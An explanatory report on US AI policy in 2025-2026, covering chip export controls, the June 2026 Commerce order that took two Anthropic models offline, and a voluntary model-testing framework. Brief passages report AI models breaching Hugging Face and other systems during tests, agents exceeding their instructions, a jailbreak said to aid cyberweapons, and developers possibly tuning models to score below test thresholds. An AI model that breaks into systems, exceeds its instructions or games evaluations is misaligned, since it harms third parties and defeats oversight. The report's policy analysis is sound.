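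Splitting the package let the less controversial parts move, but it separated them from the hardest bargain, which would trade federal safety duties for limits on state law. That bargain now depends mostly on one committee and its chair. A chair controls the committee's agenda and decides which bills get a vote (The Rio Times, *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026).

Democrats will hold these posts from January. Zoe Lofgren of California, who is in line to lead the Science Committee, named AI as a legislative priority in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. She also sits on the five-member Democratic AI commission that Jeffries set up in December 2025 to prepare a framework for Congress. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* criticised the commission because its members had received large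 donations from people and groups linked to the AI industry.

The select committee that some incoming House chairs oppose, or a joint committee with the Senate, could bring AI issues together in one place. How much influence the chairs would lose depends on the new panel's powers. The House's recent select committee on competition with China could hold hearings and publish reports but could not send bills to the floor. A similar panel would draw attention to AI and could develop expertise, but Energy and Commerce would still have to approve the FRONTIER Act. To remove that requirement, the House would have to give the new panel authority over legislation, which the existing chairs have most reason to resist.

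At the December debate, Butler did not expect Trump to sign an AI bill within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

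## Export controls on AI chips for China

The federal government already has binding power over companies that want to sell AI chips abroad. Congress granted it in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so a President does not have to stretch an old statute, as Trump did with tariffs. An exporter who ships a controlled chip without permission can face fines and prison. But the Act lets the executive branch decide most of what to control. Between January 2025 and November 2026, two Presidents and their officials repeatedly changed the rules on which American chips Chinese companies could buy or rent.

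### The path of a licence application

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export regulations and issues export licences. A licence permits its holder to send a controlled item abroad or to release controlled technology to a foreign national. BIS can also tell a single company, in an "is-informed letter", that a specified activity now needs a licence. This lets BIS act without first writing a general rule.

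In the Act, Congress called for other agencies to take part in licensing and urged Commerce to decide most applications within 30 days (U.S. Code, 2023). Under *Part 750*, BIS's regulation on processing applications, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. BIS has nine days to approve an application, begin denying it or refer it to the other departments. They then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and must give legal grounds for a denial. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

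When the departments disagree, the application moves up through a series of bodies:

| Who decides | Method | Days to decide | Days for a dissenting department to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of the Operating Committee | Chair's own decision | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
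| President | Own decision | No limit given | None |

Together with the first 39 days, these limits add up to 90 days, the deadline for settling an application or referring it to the President. Some delays do not count, such as time spent checking a foreign buyer or negotiating conditions with the applicant.

No department has a veto under this procedure. The Defense Department can object and appeal, but the other departments can outvote it and the President can overrule it. Only the head of a department can appeal to the Review Board or the President, so a Defense Secretary who wants a sale to go ahead can end his staff's opposition by declining to appeal.

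License applicants learn the decision but not what each department argued, according to a former chair of the Operating Committee writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The 2018 Act also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so courts have played a much smaller part here than in the disputes over tariffs and state laws. Congress can learn more than applicants can, because the 2018 Act lets certain committees demand licensing information. In December 2025, Rep. Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, made such a demand to Commerce about planned chip sales to China, according to Meeks's office (2025).

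### From the Diffusion Rule to the H200

In January 2025, during Biden's last days in office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. One purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using chips in third countries. That month, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* on the rule, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia alone had been adding about three gigawatts of datacentre capacity over a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

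Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, but they did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They had no replacement during those eighteen months. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared to be free to rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore.

Policy on direct sales changed even faster. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence because of the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The government placed the same restriction on AMD's comparable chip, the MI308.

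By July the government had promised to grant H20 licences, but Commerce was slow to issue them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* reported that the department had its worst licensing backlog in more than three decades, partly because of vacancies and staff cuts. In 2023 BIS had averaged 38 days per application. The first H20 licences came in August, the same week Huang met Trump, according to Share Price Target's *US licenses Nvidia*.

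In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip that it had never been allowed to sell there. Newsmax's *US Review May Mean Advanced Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China* (2025) reported that Commerce then sent the licence applications to the State, Energy and Defense departments for the usual 30-day review. The departments could still object, but any final appeal would go to Trump, who had already announced his decision.

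BIS put the new policy into a rule in January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial for H200 licences with case-by-case review. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) lists the conditions: exports must not reduce the supply available to American customers, the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. According to an account republished in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel told officials drafting the terms, "He wants this to go fast", apparently meaning Trump.

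Trade negotiators also influenced the controls, using one that BIS had justified on security grounds as a concession. BIS had extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to any business at least half owned by those companies. On 1 November 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the government would suspend this "Affiliates Rule" for a year as part of a trade deal with China. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) noted that the suspension applied worldwide, not just to Chinese companies.

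### A tax on exports

The administration also wanted a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent on the H20 and MI308, and Trump raised the share to 25 per cent for the H200.

The Constitution bans export taxes: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the cost of the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this test to a harbour charge that rose with the value of the cargo, and held that the government could not collect it on exports. A charge of a quarter of a chip's price has even less connection to the cost of reviewing a licence. The Export Control Reform Act also bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application.

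One defence is that the companies agreed to pay. Another is that the charge would be a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows if Congress has authorised it. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and under the December plan the chips would go to the United States for inspection before being shipped to China. The government would collect its 25 per cent as an import duty when they arrived in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. A challenger could answer that the chips enter the country only because the government requires it, so the duty is in effect an export tax.

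That objection is strong, but a court can rule on it only if someone sues. Nvidia and AMD would have the clearest right to do so because they would pay the charge, yet they also depend on the government for licences. If they prefer paying to losing the sales, the charge could last for a long time despite its doubtful legality.

### Approved but not delivered

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that are normally confidential, which the Act allows when secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. Companies had applied to send 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications.

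Tencent's share was 150,000 chips, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000. Together, these 272,000 chips made up 31 per cent of the total. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of companies that it links to the Chinese military. The list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and does not itself prohibit chip sales. The Pentagon, which had listed Tencent in January 2025, had the right to object to these licences, so it either objected and was overruled or let the sales through.

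Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Commerce replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements, Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reported. The approval rate offers some support for Commerce's claim, but the figures do not separate refusals from pending applications.

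None of the chips had shipped by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

The Chinese government was partly responsible for the shortfall. In December 2025 its officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and considered making them buy Chinese chips as well. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that Beijing had restricted sales of some H200 products. American licensing conditions also slowed deliveries. But because Beijing could restrict sales too, a licence from Washington was not enough to complete one.

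### The rule and listings of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the Diffusion Rule. The new rule took effect three days later, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It targets Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a datacentre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to large amounts of computing power. The threshold is about the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The rule also applies to access by companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. Linked datacentres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings. A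 supplier also needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that files monthly reports.

The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. Operators that serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* criticised BIS for claiming that renting these chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" from China but did not mention rented computing power, and officials had since suggested they would not enforce a limit on it.

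BIS issued the rule but stated that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A year before his department helped write this rule, the Treasury Secretary had announced the suspension of a less strict BIS control.

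Companies reacted quickly. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips. The newspaper cited a Financial Times report that Samsung and TSMC had paused some shipments to Chinese customers, because the rule also tightened controls on making chips that Chinese companies design.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore datacentre company, and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Lau and colleagues. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

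### Congress and the annual defence bill

Congress can take back any discretion it has delegated, but an attempt to take back some of it failed in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling abroad. Negotiators left it out of that year's defence bill, as MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reported. Nvidia had led the lobbying against it with White House support. The bill's sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, later claimed that the company had spent $5 million on the effort.

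Banks tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he sponsored in the Senate with Warren. Mast's committee approved a House version 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that the House version would have banned sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least two years.

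For certain other chips, Commerce would have had to give Congress 30 days' notice before granting a licence. Congress could then have blocked the licence by passing a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. But the President can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would have needed enough votes to override him. Congress reviews arms sales in a similar way. When it voted in 2019 to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. An outright ban is much stronger because it stays in force until it expires or a new law changes it.

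Two other bills address chip smuggling and chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act, which Mast's committee approved in March, would direct Commerce to require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, many of which come from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would have American officials first negotiate with allied governments to restrict sales to China, then impose American controls on foreign companies if the talks failed.

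Sponsors of all three bills wanted them in the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. That version had no comparable chip provisions, but the Senate's did. After the November election, Jeffries and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, supported adding chip restrictions. The White House had not endorsed the bills by 11 November, but it had contributed provisions on overseas datacentres to AI OVERWATCH, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

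Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to the three measures. He approved them on 3 December, just before Huang testified to his committee. Eastland reported the next day, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the final defence bill would include them. Negotiators had not released the bill's text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

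Accounts differ on how long the AI OVERWATCH provisions would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban in an updated draft, while Eastland reported a ban of at least 18 months. In Eastland's account, the ban covers chips of Blackwell quality, so H200 sales could continue under licence. Trump has said he does not want China to have Blackwells either, so the ban would change little at first, but it would stop him from allowing their sale later as part of a deal. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act to let foreign companies service restricted machines in China with American permission.

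If Trump objects, he will have to veto the whole defence bill, including a pay rise for the armed forces. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode the veto.

Congress is also investigating how Commerce has used its discretion. The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

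### Discretion or fixed rules

Supporters of executive discretion point to a 1998 defence bill in which Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as such. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who voted for the measure, recounts this history and argues that the three chip bills would repeat the mistake. Congress did not let the President move those satellites back to looser controls until January 2013, whereas BIS can change a rule in weeks.

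The former congressman also noted that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He blamed Biden's controls for giving Chinese suppliers the opportunity. Huang and David Sacks have made the related argument that selling American chips keeps Chinese customers dependent on them and weakens the incentive to develop rival chips.

That argument holds only if Beijing allows the dependence to develop. Huawei's growth came during months when Washington was approving H200 sales and Beijing was holding some of them back. Looser American rules cannot make Chinese customers depend on chips that Beijing discourages them from buying. American controls may well have encouraged Huawei in earlier years, but the 2026 figures don't distinguish their effect from that of Beijing's own policy.

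Those who want fixed rules distrust the people who exercise discretion. Warren argues that Huang and his allies in the administration put profit ahead of security. There has been some evidence for her side since 2025. The government reversed its H20 restriction within months, suspended a security rule as part of a trade deal and sought a share of the revenue from sales it was supposed to be screening. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued against selling chips to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia would profit from supplying them, so both companies have a commercial interest in the policy.

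A ban that expires after 18 months would be a reasonable compromise, because it would outlast a round of lobbying or trade talks without locking in a technical threshold for fifteen years. The MATCH Act is harder to defend, because foreign governments and companies can respond to American pressure by removing American parts from their products, as satellite makers did.

### What Nvidia could decide

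Nvidia needed a licence to sell H200s in China, but it chose which licences to seek and later chose to stop shipping them. It still made $2.4 billion in sales of less advanced chips in the China region in the three months to October 2026.

Nvidia can refuse customers whom the government has not yet restricted. Its general counsel put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List seventeen months later.

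Nvidia has less control over what happens after a sale. At the December hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained the company had complied with export controls. Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

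Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can report the chips' location. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia can drop its requirement at any time unless the Chip Security Act becomes law and the Commerce Department makes tracking mandatory.

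## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended its export controls from chips to AI models. On 12 June it told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Congress had passed no statute on licensing AI models, and ten days earlier Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

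### A voluntary framework

Since the spring, the White House had been looking for a way to examine models before their release. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, took the danger seriously but doubted that the President could make testing compulsory.

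They thought courts would reject the readings of IEEPA and the Communications Act needed to make testing compulsory. They also thought that a demand to hand over a model for vetting did not fit the Defense Production Act. They proposed that developers voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examine new models for two or three weeks before general release. They argued that developers had good reason to agree, because cooperating was the most likely way to avoid a mandatory system.

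Trump scrapped a first version of his order in May. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, it allowed 90 days for testing, and industry leaders objected that this would slow American developers in their race with China. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described the 90 days as mandatory, but the leaked draft quoted by Gizmodo already ruled out mandatory licensing.

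On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it was a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

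The order's disclaimer is narrow, stating only that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another section preserves every power agencies already have by law, including Commerce's power over exports. The text on the White House website also rules out any right enforceable in court, so Anthropic could not have sued on the ground that Trump had broken his word.

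### Eighteen days in June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the models' launch. The licence requirement covered anyone, anywhere, who was not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

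Anthropic had no practical way to apply such a rule to its customers. The R Street Institute pointed out that people sign up for hosted AI models with little more than an email address, and nobody asks for their nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have worked either, because users can disguise their location and many foreign nationals live in the United States. Anthropic therefore disabled both models worldwide by midnight.

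Commerce had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, and export law gives the department no clear power to do so. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans under the same letter. If AI companies build such checks, they would lose foreign customers and staff under a future letter, but not their whole market.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused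 to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this had exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic also said the government had presented its evidence only verbally, which makes the dispute hard for outsiders to judge.

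Commerce relaxed the order in stages. In the last full week of June, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to offer Mythos 5 to "trusted" American organisations. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models, and began restoring access the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026). Neither he nor Anthropic named any conditions in those announcements.

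### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick had sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. But Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

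Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Lutnick cited two provisions. One, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence use the models had, and a rule about those countries is a poor basis for barring Canadians and Germans.

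Lutnick also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This fits better because Congress did not limit it to particular countries. But the section covers only technologies that the government has identified through a process involving the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Commerce would have to show that this process had covered models like Fable.

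Even a valid letter can control only exports. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A user of a hosted model sends prompts to the developer's servers and receives answers, but not the model's weights or source code, so it is unclear whether this counts as releasing the model.

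Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. He considered the weights the clearest case of controlled technology, since they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the security problem. He suggested that some of a model's answers might also count, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include equipment for cyberattacks.

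He was much less sure about a ban on all foreign use. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign access to American software hosted online. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend those controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests members doubted that existing law covered it.

The Harvard Law Review essay raised more objections. In 2016, BIS explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it, and classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein's theory about individual answers did not match Lutnick's letter, which named the two models rather than particular outputs.

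Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But if object code is not a controlled release just because someone could reconstruct source code from it, then the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat every conversation with Fable as a controlled release.

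Anthropic's case would have had a weak point too. The regulations exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely, and the essay called this exemption a plausible defence. But it would be awkward for Anthropic to claim that it had already distributed the model while also arguing that its customers never receive it.

After *Loper Bright*, a court would interpret the statute for itself. Courts sometimes still defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations, but are reluctant to when the reading is new and conflicts with earlier guidance, as this one appears to. The government's case therefore looks reasonable for foreign staff who handle the weights but weak for ordinary users, whose access prompted the worldwide shutdown.

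Other laws would not have solved the problem. Biden's Diffusion Rule would have added model weights to the list of controlled items, but Trump's officials had abandoned it. The Treasury has used IEEPA to restrict some cloud services in its sanctions on Russia, but the Berman Amendment to IEEPA protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### Who could have stopped the order

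Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through the interagency review used for chip licences, and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore restrict a model with hundreds of millions of users after less formal review than it gives a single chip licence.

Kessler may be right about "is informed" letters in general, but his answer seems hard to reconcile with one of the provisions Lutnick cited. If no earlier interagency process had identified these models as an emerging technology, the interim controls would lack a step that Congress required.

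Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government assesses frontier models independently through CAISI. A CAISI assessment would answer the charge that Commerce acted on a competitor's or investor's word, but it would not give other departments a role in the decision.

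Courts were a limited check. The Administrative Procedure Act is mostly unavailable in export cases, so a challenger must usually rely on the Constitution or show that an official plainly exceeded his powers. Anthropic could have claimed retaliation, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in February and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The company chose to comply and negotiate. Like Nvidia when it faced a charge on its chip sales, Anthropic had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government despite its strong right to sue.

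Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that access to a hosted model is not a release and that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that has ended, unless the dispute is likely to recur and too brief for a court to resolve. An eighteen-day shutdown could be brief enough, but Legion would also have to show that it was likely to suffer another one.

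Members of Congress could question the order but not quickly reverse it. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks objected that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in early August Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats criticised the administration's "unpredictable approach" to frontier AI. An August letter on a U.S. Senate (2026) website gave the administration 30 days to explain its standards for restricting models and the legal authorities it meant to use, with a classified annex if necessary.

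### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The company had planned a public release that day, but after showing the model to the government, it limited the release to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

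The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* attributes this delay to the Anthropic order. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused a government request. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order.

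OpenAI may have delayed for twelve days to protect its reputation rather than out of fear. Ball and Frazier had predicted in May, before the order, that developers would accept two or three weeks of testing for that reason. But after 12 June, a developer deciding whether to cooperate also had to consider what Commerce might do if it refused.

### Licensing and emergency powers

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now runs a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, because officials decide which models need scrutiny, which partners get early access and when the public can use them. It warns that a President could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. The R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, reached a similar view, calling the Anthropic order the preclearance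 system that Trump had disclaimed.

An ordinary licensing system requires every developer to get permission before acting, and it usually has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. By July the administration had restricted one developer's models after their release and asked another to delay a launch, which did not yet amount to a general requirement. But Lutnick's claim to have "approved" Fable 5 suggests that officials saw themselves as granting permission. Companies had none of the procedural protections that a licensing statute normally provides.

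There is a good case for letting the government act quickly. If a newly released model allowed anyone to break into hospital networks, a rule that took months to write would come too late, and a voluntary agreement would fail if the developer disagreed about the danger. Sacks claimed that Anthropic had refused to act in such a situation. Critics of the order accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress wrote that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos, and Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe deployments.

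The July hacking incidents add some urgency, but they do not show that export controls were right. OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar breaches by its own models. The breaches happened during tests, so a ban on foreign customers would not have prevented them.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the conditions for using such a power. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to be temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It described the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, both introduced in 2026, as early attempts to address some of these issues. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei proposed that the government rely on third-party assessments and that the law guard against political favouritism.

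With mandatory disclosure, customers would have learned the order's legal basis on 12 June instead of four days later from Bloomberg. With prompt judicial review, a judge could have asked whether GPT-5.5 had found the same flaws and, if so, why Commerce had restricted only Anthropic. A 14-day limit on the order would have forced Commerce to justify any extension by 26 June.

A congressional override would be the weakest of the safeguards if the president could veto it, as with the override proposed for chip licences. Congress would have more control if a restriction expired unless both chambers voted to extend it. But a restriction on a dangerous model could then lapse because the Senate was busy or divided.

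The Remote Access Security Act would address a different weakness, the doubt about whether export controls cover remote use. Extending the controls to remote use would give Commerce a stronger legal basis, but it would not by itself settle when Commerce may use them or how a company can object.

### What became of the framework

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in July. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

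According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This leaves a significant gap, since a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours but cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Export controls may not fill the gap, because they exempt widely distributed software.

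Publishing the framework's detailed hacking tests could help attackers, and developers that knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it. But the government could publish deadlines, appeal procedures and the rules for choosing trusted partners without revealing the tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called the framework's secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

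The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described the accord as a shift from June's government scrutiny towards corporate "self-policing".

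On 16 October, the NSA and two other agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. Trump's new AI task force was due to report within 120 days on subjects including standards for advanced models. Its charter includes the question of whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

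On 3 December, administration officials met the accord's signatories and set dates for hiring auditors and reviewing compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House statement that CNA reported did not mention the June framework.

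## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company to allow this, then instead moved to exclude it from military supply chains under two statutes. Anthropic was already suing the government when the Commerce Department's export order took its models offline in June. By early December, one federal court had struck down the exclusion under one of the statutes, and another court had upheld it under the other.

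### Two restrictions on Claude

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out a contract history that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

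Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed the military to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyze foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model the Pentagon had installed.

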